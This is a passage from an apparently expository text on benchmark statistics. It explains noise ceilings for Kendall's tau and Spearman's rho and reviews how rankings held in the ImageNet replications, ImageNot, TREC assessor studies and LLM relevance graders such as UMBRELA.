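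A second study with new questions has the same probability, q = 0.74, of getting the order right. Both studies are right with probability q² and both are wrong with probability (1 − q)², so they agree with probability 0.74² + 0.26² = 0.62, which is only slightly higher than the 0.5 for two coin tosses.

Kendall's τ counts an agreement as +1 and a disagreement as −1. The studies disagree with probability 2q(1 − q), so the pair's expected contribution to τ, before averaging over pairs, is

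q² + (1 − q)² − 2q(1 − q) = (2q − 1)²

The contribution is 0.23 for the 2-point gap and rises steeply as the gap grows. In this table, the weaker model's true accuracy is always 60%, and each study tests each model on 500 questions.

| True gap | q | Chance that two studies agree | Contribution to τ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 point | 0.63 | 53% | 0.06 |
| 2 points | 0.74 | 62% | 0.23 |
| 5 points | 0.95 | 90% | 0.81 |
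| 10 points | above 0.999 | 99.9% | above 0.99 |

To agree on the 2-point gap 90% of the time, each study would need about 3,100 questions per model.

These figures assume that the two models answer different questions. In most studies all the models answer the same ones, which reduces the error in the gap between two scores, because an unusually hard set lowers both. If the correlation between the two models' right and wrong answers is 0.5, the standard error of the 2-point gap falls to 2.2 points, q rises to 0.82, and the two studies agree 71% of the time.

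### From pairs to a noise ceiling

The noise ceiling for τ is the average of (2q − 1)² over all pairs of models, where q is the chance that either study orders a given pair correctly. If one study is more precise than the other, each pair contributes (2q₁ − 1)(2q₂ − 1) instead, where q₁ and q₂ are the two studies' values of q.

*STRABLE* (2026) derives the same result in different notation. The paper presents a benchmark of 108 data tables for comparing machine-learning methods on tables that contain text. It treats the tables as a random sample from a larger population, in order to estimate how well the ranking of methods would hold on another sample. Let Δ be the true difference between two methods' average scores, N the number of tables, and σ the standard deviation of a method's random error on one table. The expected τ between two independent benchmarks is then the average over pairs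 of

erf²(|Δ|√N / (2σ))

The error function, erf, comes from the area under a normal curve. If the errors are independent and normally distributed, erf(|Δ|√N / (2σ)) equals 2q − 1, so the two formulas are identical. With questions instead of tables, Δ = 0.02, N = 500 and σ = 0.49 again give 0.23.

A measured ranking agrees more with the true order than with another measured ranking, because the true order contains no errors. For the 2-point gap, a pair then contributes 2q − 1, or 0.48, instead of the square of that value. *STRABLE* estimates that its ranking of methods has a τ of about 0.93 with the true order, and that two independent benchmarks of its size would have a τ of about 0.90 with each other. Two fairly accurate rankings can therefore have a disappointing correlation with each other.

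A pair of methods is also harder to order when the gap between them varies more from table to table. In an extended version of the model, the gap varies because methods respond differently to features of the tables, such as the length of the text. A method that trails the leader by 0.20 on average can then be harder to separate from it than one that trails by 0.05, if the first method's gap varies five times as much.

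### Why a narrow range of models lowers the ceiling

If five models have true accuracies spaced 10 points apart, from 40% to 80%, and each answers 500 questions, the noise ceiling for τ is above 0.99. The ceiling is 0.92 if the models are 5 points apart, from 50% to 70%, and 0.57 if they are 2 points apart, from 58% to 66%. At 0.57, two sound studies of the same ability would agree on only 78% of the pairs. The tests are about equally precise in all three cases. With 2,000 questions, the lowest ceiling would rise to 0.86.

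Yauney, Warraich and Swayamdipta (2025), in *How Reliable is Language Model Micro-Benchmarking?*, measured this effect with real models. They used several methods to select small sets of questions from large benchmarks, and checked how often each small set ordered two models the same way as the full benchmark. They then found the smallest gap in accuracy between two models at which the small set and the full benchmark agreed at least 80% of the time. Most of the 32 models of similar size (8 billion parameters) scored between 27% and 40% on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam. With 25 questions, every selection method needed a gap of 5 points or more, but 51% of the pairs were no more than 5 points apart. With 1,000 questions, a gap of 2 points was enough for most methods, but 21% of the pairs were still too close to order this reliably.

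Their results also show why τ values from different sets of models can't be compared directly. One method for choosing ten questions gave a τ of 0.73 with the full BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and 0.43 with the full set of GPQA science questions. In both cases it could reliably order models at least 6 points apart. The difference in τ is probably largely due to the models' range of scores, which was 25% to 75% on BIG-Bench Hard but only 21% to 45% on GPQA.

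A wide range of scores doesn't help two rankings agree if the measurement error is equally wide. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) compared benchmarks by the spread of scores across models and by the noise, meaning the random variation in a single model's score near the end of its training. The ratio of spread to noise predicted how well a ranking from small models would hold for large ones, with a correlation of 0.79 across benchmarks, while neither measure predicted this alone.

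### Estimating the ceiling from data

Using observed accuracies in the formula in place of the unknown true ones overestimates the ceiling, because random error spreads the scores out. Two equally good models should contribute 0, since neither order is correct, but their observed scores nearly always differ, and the formula then gives them 1/3 on average.

A safer method is to split the test questions at random into two halves, rank the models on each half and compute τ between the rankings. Since the halves share no questions, an error that favours a model in one half doesn't carry over to the other. Averaging τ over many splits gives a stable estimate.

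The result is the ceiling for two tests of half the length, so it is too low for the full test. The Spearman–Brown formula corrects this for Pearson's r, and roughly for Spearman's ρ. If two halves have a correlation of r, two full-length tests should have a correlation of 2r/(1 + r), so 0.80 becomes 0.89. Kendall's τ has no equally simple formula, because the correction depends on all the gaps between the models. *STRABLE* computed τ between non-overlapping subsets of up to 54 tables, then fitted a curve and extended it to 108. This raised the estimate from 0.86 to the 0.90 given above.

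In *BenchBrowser*, Diddee, Yauney and colleagues (2026) examined whether benchmarks that supposedly test the same skill rank models alike. Their tool searches more than 20 collections for test questions relevant to a stated use, such as solving puzzles. They ranked eight models on the questions it found and on an established benchmark for the same use. To compare sets of equal size, they drew random subsets of the benchmark, each as large as the set of questions found, and averaged τ between the two rankings over 50 draws. For reference, they also computed τ between a subset and the full benchmark, and between two subsets.

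They call the first value a ceiling and subtract the observed τ from it to measure how far the rankings diverge. However, the observed τ compares two small sets of questions, so the value for two subsets is the fairer reference. The first value is too high because the full benchmark has less random error than a subset. For example, a pair with q = 0.9 contributes 0.80 when a subset is compared with an error-free ranking, and 0.64 when two subsets are compared. Subtracting from the ceiling would therefore show some divergence even if the retrieved questions measured exactly the same skill. But the two reference values were close for most uses, and the observed τ was often far below both, sometimes near zero or negative. Random error is unlikely to explain differences that large.

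Overlap between subsets is another source of bias, and it makes the estimated ceiling too high. Two random subsets of 500 questions from a pool of 1,000 share about 250 questions, so they also share part of their error. Non-overlapping subsets avoid this.

### Reading an observed correlation against the ceiling

For the five models spaced 2 points apart, an observed τ of 0.6 is about as high as one could expect. For the five spaced 10 points apart, the same τ would be strong evidence that the setup changed their order. The ceiling is an average, so a single comparison can fall above or below it by chance, especially with few models.

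A range of plausible τ values is therefore more useful than a single ceiling. *STRABLE* ranked methods separately in each of eight application fields and compared each ranking with the one from all 108 tables. For each field, it also drew 200 random sets of the same number of tables to see how low τ would fall by chance. The six food tables had a τ of 0.27, below the 95% range for random sets of six. Education was borderline at 0.54, and the other six fields fell within their ranges.

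Researchers can also check individual pairs of models. In the invented studies A and B, V led W by 7 points in A and trailed it by 3 in B. If each study tested each model on 500 questions, V's lead in A would be 2.7 standard errors, but W's lead in B would be about one. Random error in study B could easily explain the swap.

Some reversals are too large for measurement error to explain. In *Measured or Real?*, Li and Ni (2026) tested 15 openly available language models on the 2,365 questions of ARC-Easy, a school science test, with zero or two worked examples in the prompt. Llama-3.2-3B led Qwen2-1.5B by 3.8 points without examples and trailed it by 16.6 points with them. The confidence intervals for both gaps excluded zero, even after adjustment for the number of comparisons. Across four benchmarks, 16 of 270 pairs reversed this clearly, and most of those involved Llama-3.2-3B. On ARC-Easy,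 its drop disappeared when the two examples were given as earlier turns of a chat. A single τ over all the models would not have shown that one model and one prompt format caused much of the disagreement.

### Spearman's correction for unreliability

In 1904 Spearman proposed a way to estimate what a correlation would be without random error:

corrected r = observed r / √(R₁R₂)

R₁ and R₂ are the reliabilities of the two sets of scores, where reliability is the share of the variance between models that comes from true differences. The formula works because independent errors cancel out of the covariance on average but inflate the variances in the denominator of the correlation. *Accounting for Experimental Noise* explains this for measurements of genes and proteins.

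With 500 questions and accuracies near 60%, the variance of the error is about 4.8 squared points. The reliability is then 100/104.8, or 0.95, if the models' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 10 points, but only 4/8.8, or 0.45, if the standard deviation is 2 points. When two studies are equally reliable, their reliability is the noise ceiling for Pearson's r. Dividing an observed r of 0.40 by this ceiling gives 0.42 for the widely spread models and 0.88 for the closely matched ones.

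The correction is fair if the errors are independent and the reliabilities are well known. For τ, dividing by the ceiling can overstate agreement even then. Suppose five models form two close pairs and one model stands far from the rest. For each close pair q is 0.74, and both studies always order the other eight pairs correctly. The ceiling is (8 + 2 × 0.23)/10 = 0.846. Now suppose the second setup reverses the true order of both close pairs but keeps the gaps the same size. The true τ is then (8 − 2)/10 = 0.6. But each close pair contributes only −0.23 on average to the observed τ, so the observed τ averages 0.754. Dividing that by 0.846 gives 0.89 instead of 0.6.

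The division gives an inaccurate result because it assumes that the setup reverses close and distant pairs equally often. A small interaction can reverse only close pairs, so the corrected τ will often be too high. If the setup mainly reversed distant pairs, the corrected τ would be too low.

Poorly estimated reliabilities cause larger errors. Li and Ni compared two measures of how hard images are for a classifier to learn, using about 500 images in each of 100 classes. Some estimated reliabilities were close to zero, and Spearman's formula gave correlations above 1 in magnitude for 70 of the classes. In a simulation with a true correlation of 0.80, *Why many studies of individual differences with inhibition tasks* reports corrected values from 0.38 to 1.72. Capping values above 1 at 1 hides the problem, because the result then looks like perfect agreement.

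Li and Ni propose correcting the correlation only when both reliabilities are significantly above zero, and then dividing by the upper end of their confidence intervals to avoid correcting too much. In simulations with 500 items, this reduced the mean squared error from 0.105 to 0.048. With 20 items and a reliability of 0.2, it left the correlation uncorrected 94% of the time, and many comparisons of AI models have fewer than 20 items. The correction is thus safest when the reliabilities are high, but it also changes the result least in those cases.

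A corrected value also needs its own confidence interval. Moss (2019), in *Correcting for attenuation due to measurement error*, offers a cautious method because the usual intervals miss the true value too often in small samples. Readers should also see the figures behind the correction, as in *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026), which reports the observed Spearman correlations and split-half reliabilities next to the corrected values.

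### When both studies use the same test items

Independent errors always lower a positive correlation on average. *Corruption of the Pearson correlation coefficient by measurement error* (Saccenti, Hendriks and Smilde, 2020) shows that shared errors can raise or lower it. If two studies use the same 500 questions and those questions happen to suit one model, its score rises in both, and the studies may agree on the wrong order.

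For the models at 60% and 62%, a correlation of 0.5 between the two studies' errors would raise the chance that the studies rank the pair in the same order from 62% to 74%. The pair's contribution to τ would double, from 0.23 to 0.47, though neither study would be more likely to find the true order. Li and Ni found a similar effect when they computed both of their difficulty measures from the same training run. The errors had a correlation of 0.28, and in a simulation an error correlation of 0.3 raised the estimated correlation between the measures by 0.15. They avoided this by computing each measure from a separate run.

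Using the same questions is still the right design for testing whether a new prompt changes the order of the models, because differences between questions then don't obscure the effect. The ceiling should come from repeated runs on those questions, since splitting them would reintroduce error from differences between questions. Even a τ of 1 would show only that the order held on those questions, and the models might rank differently on a new set.

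## Same models, new test images: the ImageNet replications

We can test directly whether models keep their order on new questions by building a second test the same way as the first. In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) did this for two well-known image classification tests. Nearly every model scored much lower on the new images, but the order of the models hardly changed.

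CIFAR-10 has very small photographs in ten classes, such as cats, ships and trucks. ImageNet has larger photographs in 1,000 classes, including many breeds of dog. For almost a decade, researchers had been tuning their models against the same test images, 10,000 for CIFAR-10 and 50,000 for ImageNet. Some of the progress could therefore have come from overfitting, which here means picking designs that happened to suit those particular images.

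### How they rebuilt the test sets

For CIFAR-10, Recht and colleagues selected 2,000 new images from the larger collection that the original images came from, matching the mix of subjects within each class (for example, the most common kind of airplane is the stealth bomber). For ImageNet, they downloaded about 208,000 candidates from the photo site Flickr, mostly from the year or two after the original collection ended. Paid workers on the task website Amazon Mechanical Turk then viewed the images in grids of 48 and ticked those that showed a given class.

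An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who tick it, which roughly measures how clearly the image shows its class. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could choose ten new images per class with about the same selection frequencies as the originals. They finished both test sets before running any model on them.

They then tested 34 models on CIFAR-10 and 67 on ImageNet, from methods that predate modern neural networks to the best models of 2018. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and, for the neural networks, by about 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The ImageNet loss was equal to roughly five years of progress in the field. Straight lines fit the results well (in percent):

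CIFAR-10: new accuracy = 1.69 × old accuracy − 72.7

ImageNet: new accuracy = 1.11 × old accuracy − 20.2

A slope above 1 means that the better models lost less accuracy. On CIFAR-10, the best model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5% and the weakest model's from 83.3% to 67.9%.

### The rank tables

Recht and colleagues list every model's rank on the old and new images, which is enough to calculate both coefficients.

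| | CIFAR-10 | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 34 | 67 |
| Range of old accuracies | 83% to 98% | 21% to 83% |
| Σd² | 102 | 152 |
| Spearman's ρ | 0.984 | 0.997 |
| Pairs that changed order | 25 of 561 | 39 of 2,211 |
| Kendall's τ | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Largest move | 4 places | 5 places |

The top four models on CIFAR-10 kept their ranks. On ImageNet, the top four models moved from first to third, second to fourth, third to second, and fourth to first. Spearman's ρ for those four ImageNet models alone is −0.8.

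That reversal means very little, however. The four entries are two designs, PNASNet and NASNet, each in two software versions. On the new images they all scored 72.1% or 72.2%, with 95% confidence intervals of about 0.9 points either way. Even on the old images, only 0.4 points separated first from fourth. The new test therefore doesn't show which model is best, although ρ over the whole list is almost 1.

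### Does the preserved order rule out overfitting?

Recht and colleagues divide the drop in accuracy into three parts. The first is random sampling error, which is too small to matter here because 10,000 images measure accuracy to within about 1 point. The second is the effect of overfitting to the old images. The third is the distribution gap, the effect of any systematic difference between the old and new images, such as the new ones being harder.

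With only one model, we can't tell whether accuracy dropped because of overfitting or because the new images are harder. But across models, the later ones lost the least accuracy on the new images. If overfitting were the cause, they should have lost the most, because they came out of more rounds of tuning on the same test images. Recht and colleagues conclude that overfitting is an unlikely explanation and that the new images are probably harder.

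This conclusion depends on the slope of the line, which rank correlation ignores. Suppose four models score 70, 75, 80 and 85% on the old images and 60, 61, 62 and 63% on the new ones. Then ρ is 1, but the gap between the worst and best models has shrunk from 15 points to 3, as one would expect from heavy overfitting. The preserved order shows only that any overfitting was not uneven enough to put clearly worse models ahead of better ones.

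The slope also depends on the scale. Because percentages have a ceiling, a test that is equally harder for every model produces a slope above 1 on CIFAR-10 even if the models' relative ability hasn't changed. Recht and colleagues found that their ImageNet results fit a line better on the probit scale, which replaces each accuracy with the point on a standard normal curve that has that share of the area to its left. On this scale, the distance between the weakest and the best CIFAR-10 model is 1.18 on the old images and 1.23 on the new ones, a ratio of 1.04 instead of the 1.69 on the percentage scale. The distance between AlexNet, a network from 2012, and the best ImageNet model is 0.79 on the old images and 0.74 on the new ones, a ratio of 0.94.

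So the gains carried over almost in full, but it is misleading to say that they grew. This is good evidence against heavy overfitting. The ratio of 0.94 isn't clear evidence of mild overfitting, because a difference between the two sets of images could also explain it. In a simple model that Recht and colleagues propose, each image has a difficulty and each classifier has a skill, and the ratio falls below 1 if difficulty varies more among the new images than among the old ones.

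They acknowledge a gap in the argument. If tuning on the old images had inflated every model's score by about the same amount, the order and the slope would not have changed. Testing for this would require images from the original collection that nobody had used.

*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) attributes most of the ImageNet drop to bias in how the new test images were selected. Only about ten workers had judged each image, so the selection frequencies were noisy. The Flickr candidates were also worse on average than the ImageNet images, which had already been filtered. When a candidate and an ImageNet image had the same high measured frequency, the candidate's was therefore more likely to be an overestimate. Engstrom and colleagues compare this to flipping each coin in a pile of fair coins ten times and keeping those that always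 land heads. The kept coins have the same record as two-headed coins, but they probably won't all land heads on the next ten flips.

The first measurements had shown a slightly higher average selection frequency for the new images than for the old ones, but with 40 new judgments per image, the averages were 80.7% for the new images and 85.2% for the old. After correcting for this bias, Engstrom and colleagues could explain all but 3.6 points (± 1.5) of the average 11.7-point drop in accuracy. Overfitting could explain some of the remainder, as could other differences between the images.

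In the original experiment, Recht and colleagues also built two more ImageNet test sets from the same candidates, using images with higher selection frequencies. The average change in accuracy was −11.8 points on the main set, −3.2 on the second and +2.1 on the one with the most frequently selected images. A straight line fit the relation between original and new accuracy well on all three sets, so the models' relative standing held up even though their scores depended on how the images were selected.

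### ImageNot: a dataset designed to be different

The new ImageNet test used the same classes, photo site, kind of human labelling and models as the original, and all the models were trained on ImageNet. It therefore can't show whether the models' order depends on these shared features. *ImageNot* (Salaudeen and Hardt, 2024; revised December 2025) removed all of them.

ImageNot matches ImageNet only in size, with 1,000 classes and 1,000 examples of each. Salaudeen and Hardt chose classes that don't occur in ImageNet and took the images from LAION-5B, a collection of more than five billion captioned web images. No person checked the labels. A text-only language model compared each caption with the dictionary definition of a class, and the closest matches went into the dataset. A neural network could tell ImageNet and ImageNot images apart with 97% accuracy. When Recht and colleagues trained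 networks to tell their new CIFAR-10 images from the old ones, the best got 53%, barely better than guessing.

Salaudeen and Hardt then trained nine well-known network architectures from scratch on ImageNot, including AlexNet, ResNet, a Vision Transformer and EfficientNet. Since they knew which order would count as a success, they could have tuned a model until it reached its expected rank. To prevent this, they fixed the number of tuning runs per model in advance and widened the search for better settings only if some model failed to train.

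All nine models ranked in the same order on ImageNot as on ImageNet, so ρ and τ are both 1. Accuracies ran from 57% to 85% on ImageNet and from about 40% to 60% on ImageNot. Dividing each model's accuracy by AlexNet's on the same dataset gave two sets of ratios with a Pearson correlation of 0.99 and a slope of 1.01, so the relative sizes of the improvements carried over too.

A perfect match or a perfect reversal of nine models would occur by chance only about five times in a million, so the two rankings are certainly related. But this doesn't show that architectures never change places. Among the 67 models that Recht and colleagues tested, 39 pairs did, yet nine models drawn at random from those 67 would be in the same order in both rankings about half the time. Nine models form only 36 pairs, and most pairs are easy to order when the models vary so widely in quality. Salaudeen and Hardt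 also chose milestones, designs that had each marked a notable change, so their models probably varied widely in quality too.

Salaudeen and Hardt's other results suggest that the order held only to within measurement error, not exactly. A few of the nine architectures have very similar accuracies on ImageNet. When they trained all nine on CIFAR-10 three times each, some changed places, but only where their error bars overlapped. When they blurred, cropped or otherwise altered the test images, ConvNeXt overtook EfficientNet on both datasets and MobileNet did slightly better than expected on ImageNot.

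Results from other image datasets are more mixed. In *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025) cite a 2019 study by Kornblith and colleagues as showing that the ranking of 16 ImageNet models held almost perfectly on other tasks. Salaudeen and Hardt note a strong correlation in the same study, but say that the rankings did not replicate cleanly on some smaller and older datasets. Freiesleben and Zezulka conclude that ImageNet scores are much stronger evidence of which models classify images better than of how accurate those models are. That seems right when the differences between models are clear.

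### When the labels are wrong

Models kept their order on ImageNot even though many of its labels are wrong. This can happen because, if 30% of labels are wrong at random, every model's accuracy falls to about 70% of what it was, which leaves the order unchanged. ImageNot accuracies are about 70% of the ImageNet ones at both ends of the range, although harder images may have contributed to this. *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks*, a summary of research by Hardt's group at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, reports a proof that, when annotators are unreliable, collecting one noisy label per image is the best policy for ranking models.

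Errors that follow a pattern are more dangerous because models can learn the pattern. Beyer, Hénaff and colleagues (2020) checked for this in *Are we done with ImageNet?* by relabelling the 50,000 original test images. ImageNet gives each image one label, even if it shows a desk, a monitor and a keyboard. They used a varied group of models to propose labels, asked five people to judge each proposal, and counted a model's answer as correct if it matched any accepted label. They dropped about 3,000 images that had no accepted label.

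An extra point of accuracy on the old labels went with 0.86 points on the new ones among the weaker half of the models, but only 0.51 points among the stronger half. Scores nearing 100% don't fully explain this difference, because on the probit scale the gain from ResNet-152 to Noisy Student, the best single model, is still smaller with the new labels (0.29) than with the old ones (0.41).

Beyer and colleagues also found signs that the best models had learned the habits of the original labellers. Most ImageNet pictures of a desktop computer also show a monitor and a keyboard, so a model that picked one of the correct labels at random would match the official label about 30% of the time. Two of the best models matched it 71% of the time. The replication by Recht and colleagues could not have detected this kind of overfitting. It copied the original labelling procedure, so a model that had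 learned the labellers' habits would have kept its advantage on the new images.

Rank correlation barely shows the weakening. Beyer and colleagues list accuracy on the old and new labels for 29 single models, which form 406 pairs. Only two pairs are in opposite orders, and one more is tied on the old labels, so τ-b is 0.99. Among the 14 best models it is still 0.97. The top two models, Noisy Student and BiT-L, count as a pair in full agreement because Noisy Student leads on both sets of labels, but its lead is 0.83 points on the old labels and only 0.01 points, a difference of a few images, on the new ones.

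The high τ is also less impressive because only the marking changed, so the two accuracies share part of their random error.

### How much of the agreement comes from the wide range of models?

The ImageNet models tested by Recht and colleagues scored from 21% to 83%, and a wide range makes a high rank correlation easier to reach. Without the six weakest models, which all scored below 60%, ρ is still 0.996, so the extremes are not the main reason for the high correlation. But the remaining 61 models still span 14 points, and most pairs among them differ by much more than the test's error.

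The correlation is lower among models with similar scores. When the top 60 models by old rank are split into six consecutive blocks of ten, scores within each block differ by at most 3 points, and ρ ranges from 0.64 to 0.95, with an average of 0.85.

About 260 of the 2,211 model pairs were less than 1 point apart on the old images, and all 39 reversals were among them, so about 15% of these close pairs changed places. On CIFAR-10, no pair more than about 0.8 points apart changed places either.

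The wide range explains why τ is 0.96 for the whole list but would be about 0.7 for the close pairs alone. Sampling error could account for the lower figure, so it isn't evidence that the new images favoured some models over others. By a rough calculation, sampling error alone would reverse 15 to 20% of such close pairs in a test of 10,000 images, if the correlation between two models' right and wrong answers is 0.5 or slightly higher.

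Differences of less than a point therefore remain uncertain. Under the same assumption about correlated answers, about 50,000 new images would be needed for two standard errors to equal a true gap of 0.4 points, the old distance between first and fourth place. The near-perfect agreement also comes from image classifiers that all did the same task. Benchmarks for language models test more varied skills and agree less well.

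## Same outputs, different graders: search engines and machine translation

Beyer and colleagues relabelled the ImageNet test images and graded the same model answers against the new labels. Researchers who evaluate search systems have studied this kind of regrading since the 1960s, because two people often disagree about whether a document answers a query. They use Kendall's τ to check whether the disagreement changes the ranking of the systems.

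### Voorhees's experiment

The US standards institute NIST runs a yearly evaluation called the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC). Research groups search the same documents for the same queries (called topics) and submit their ranked results. NIST pools the top results from all the groups, and an assessor reads the pool and decides which documents are relevant. Documents outside the pool count as irrelevant. NIST scores every system against these relevance judgments, which are expensive to make. A typical task takes six contractors two to four weeks, according to *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* (Soboroff, 2024).

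Usually only one assessor judges each topic, so critics asked whether a different assessor would have put a different system first. Voorhees tested this with data from TREC's fourth round in *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Measurement of Retrieval Effectiveness* (2000, first presented in 1998). For 48 topics, two more assessors independently judged a sample of each topic's pool. Each sample held up to 200 documents that the first assessor had judged relevant and 200 that the first assessor had rejected.

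Choosing one of the three assessors for each topic gives 3⁴⁸ possible answer keys, or about 8 × 10²². Voorhees ranked 33 systems under many of these keys by mean average precision, a score that rewards a system for listing relevant documents early. The mean τ between the rankings was 0.938, according to *Consistency*, a NIST slide about the study. The 33 systems form 528 pairs, and about 16 of those pairs were typically in opposite orders under two different answer keys.

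The assessors themselves agreed much less. *Variations in Relevance Judgments and the Shelf Life of Test Collections* (Parry, Fröbe and colleagues, 2025) puts the overlap in Voorhees's study at 0.36, meaning that two assessors both chose about a third of the documents that at least one of them called relevant.

The ranking can stay stable despite this much disagreement for two reasons. First, a strict assessor lowers every system's score on a topic, which mostly shifts the scores without changing their order. Second, an assessor's odd choices may favour different systems on different topics, so their effects largely cancel when the scores are averaged over 48 topics. Averaging would not remove a preference for the same systems on every topic.

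The absolute scores changed with the assessor. Voorhees therefore calls the absolute score "not meaningful" in the lecture slides *Philosophy of IR Evaluation* and warns against comparing scores from two different TREC collections.

Parry and colleagues repeated the experiment on a modern test, the 2019 TREC Deep Learning track. Its topics are short queries with no description of what the searcher wants, and its assessors use four grades of relevance instead of two. Eight researchers rejudged the documents, two to a topic. The overlap was only 0.15, but τ was 0.897. (They list 0.890 for Voorhees's study, which is lower than NIST's mean.) Even so, some systems lost many places under the new judgments, especially proprietary language models and systems trained to imitate them. Parry and colleagues suspect that years of development on this one test have fitted such systems to the original assessors'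 opinions.

### The 0.9 rule

*Overview of EIREX 2010* (2012), which covers a smaller search evaluation, reports that τ ranged from 0.841 to 0.996 in Voorhees's study and that Voorhees concluded correlations above 0.9 can be considered reliable. The reasoning is that a cheaper way of judging should be good enough if it agrees with the official ranking about as well as a second assessor would. The 0.9 threshold therefore began as a rough noise ceiling for one group of systems, one set of topics and one scoring measure.

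A τ of 0.9 soon became a general target. Yilmaz, Aslam and Robertson (2008), in *A New Rank Correlation Coefficient for Information Retrieval*, observed that researchers often treated rankings with a τ of at least 0.9 as "effectively equivalent". The threshold is still in use. *Benchmarking LLM-based Relevance Judgment Methods* (2025) suggests it as the minimum for replacing human labels with those of a large language model (LLM).

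However, the ceiling depends on the scoring measure. When the EIREX organisers compared 5,000 random pairs of human answer keys, the mean τ was 0.927 for average precision, 0.868 for the share of relevant documents in the top ten, and 0.739 for reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the first relevant document. By the 0.9 rule, human assessors could not replace each other when the measure was reciprocal rank.

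τ also doesn't show whether a swap matters. Two systems that swap places may have performed almost equally, and in EIREX none of the swaps was statistically significant. *How Discriminative Are Your Qrels?* (2023) therefore reports two figures alongside τ ("qrels" are relevance judgments). One is the share of significant differences found with the cheap judgments that are also found with the full judgments. The other is the share of those found with the full judgments that are also found with the cheap ones.

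Kendall's τ counts a swap at the bottom of the list the same as one at the top. Researchers have proposed more new coefficients in response to this objection than to any other. A τ of 0.9 means that 5% of the pairs are reversed. If the best 17 of 75 systems came out in exactly the opposite order and the rest kept their places, 136 of the 2,775 pairs would be reversed and τ would still be 0.90.

Yilmaz and colleagues found a less extreme case in real data from TREC's eighth round. They compared the official ranking with one from a much smaller pool, made up of only the top six results from each system. Over all systems τ was 0.898, almost enough to pass the rule, but it was 0.156 among the ten best systems and 0.909 among the ten worst. When the pool held only the top result from each system, τ was 0.733 overall and −0.378 among the ten best. The small pools produced the wrong order for the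 best systems, which are the ones researchers mostly want to identify.

### AP correlation and rank-biased overlap

Yilmaz and colleagues proposed the AP correlation, named after average precision. It checks each system only against the systems ranked above it. Let C(i) be the number of systems above position i in the new ranking that truly belong above the system at position i. For N systems,

τ_AP = (2 / (N − 1)) × Σ C(i)/(i − 1) − 1

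where the sum runs from i = 2 to N. Dividing by i − 1 gives every position the same weight, although the second position involves only one comparison and the last involves N − 1. Comparisons near the top therefore count for more. If errors are spread evenly over the list, the AP correlation equals τ on average, so a value well below τ means that the errors are concentrated at the top.

Rank-biased overlap (RBO), which William Webber, Alistair Moffat and Justin Zobel introduced in 2010, compares the tops of two lists at increasing depths. At depth d, A(d) is the share of the first d entries that the two lists have in common, whatever their order. RBO is a weighted average of these shares:

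RBO = (1 − p) × Σ pᵈ⁻¹ A(d)

The researcher chooses p between 0 and 1. With p = 0.9, each depth has 0.9 times the weight of the one before it. The sum runs over all depths, so for short lists researchers often rescale it so that identical lists score 1. Unlike τ, RBO also works when each list contains entries that the other lacks.

In an example from Yilmaz and colleagues, the true order of eight systems is 1 to 8. One method scrambles the top four, and another scrambles the bottom four.

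| Ranking | τ | AP correlation | RBO (p = 0.9, rescaled) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 3, 1, 2, 5, 6, 7, 8 | 0.64 | 0.24 | 0.62 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4, 8, 7, 5, 6 | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.93 |

Both rankings reverse five of the 28 pairs, so τ can't tell them apart.

RBO is read on a different scale from τ and ρ. It ranges from 0 to 1, and two unrelated orders of the same eight systems would average about 0.49 instead of 0, because both lists contain all the same systems by depth eight. *RAGEAR* (2026), which presents a university course recommender, reports an RBO of about 0.96 between human and LLM ratings. It sensibly reports τ and ρ as well.

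Weighting the top also makes a coefficient more sensitive to noise there. Among eight systems, swapping first and second place lowers the AP correlation by 0.29, while swapping seventh and eighth lowers it by 0.04. Either swap lowers τ by 0.07. If the two best systems are practically tied, a large drop in the AP correlation may be only noise. In long lists, the noise can instead come from many unimportant entries, whose order is mostly random and lowers τ. *A Weighted Correlation Index for Rankings with Ties* (2014) proposes a weighted τ for that case.

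### AI graders and UMBRELA

Microsoft's Bing has used LLMs alongside human experts to judge search results since late 2022. *UMBRELA* (2024) presents an open-source version of Bing's method. The program gives an LLM a query and a passage and asks for a grade from 0 (nothing to do with the query) to 3 (dedicated to the query and containing an answer).

In *A Large-Scale Study of Relevance Assessments with Large Language Models*, Upadhyay, Campos and colleagues (2024) tested UMBRELA with OpenAI's GPT-4o on new topics from TREC 2024. Nineteen teams had submitted 77 sets of results, and NIST's assessors judged 27 topics without LLM help. The main measure was nDCG, which gives more credit for relevant passages near the top of the list and equals 1 for an ideal order. The τ between the human and LLM rankings was 0.890 on the first 20 results (nDCG@20) and 0.944 on the first 100.

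When Upadhyay and colleagues computed τ separately for each topic, the average for nDCG@20 was only 0.553. Averaging scores over topics thus removes much of the disagreement on single topics, as it did with Voorhees's human assessors. With random samples of nine topics, the overall τ fell to 0.768.

UMBRELA was also more lenient than the assessors. Of about 332 passages per topic, the assessors called 172 irrelevant and UMBRELA 108. The two agreed on the top grade for 263 passages, but UMBRELA gave that grade to another 384 that the assessors placed one grade lower. Leniency doesn't change the ranking if it helps all the systems equally, but it may help some more than others. *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores* (Mackenzie, 2026) found that LLM grades can depend heavily on a passage's length and on superficial matches in wording, so an LLM grader could favour a system that returns longer passages.

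Farzi and Dietz (2025), in *Does UMBRELA Work on Other LLMs?*, replaced GPT-4o with other models and measured agreement on rankings and on individual labels. They measured label agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which is 1 when two graders always agree and 0 when they agree only as often as expected by chance. The table shows τ for the system rankings and κ for the four-grade labels in three years of the TREC Deep Learning track.

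| Grader | 2019: τ | 2019: κ | 2020: τ | 2020: κ | 2023: τ | 2023: κ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.893 | 0.361 | 0.943 | 0.351 | 0.911 | 0.308 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.898 | 0.360 | 0.940 | 0.358 | 0.929 | 0.262 |
| LLaMA-3.3-70B | 0.869 | 0.266 | 0.911 | 0.247 | 0.946 | 0.233 |
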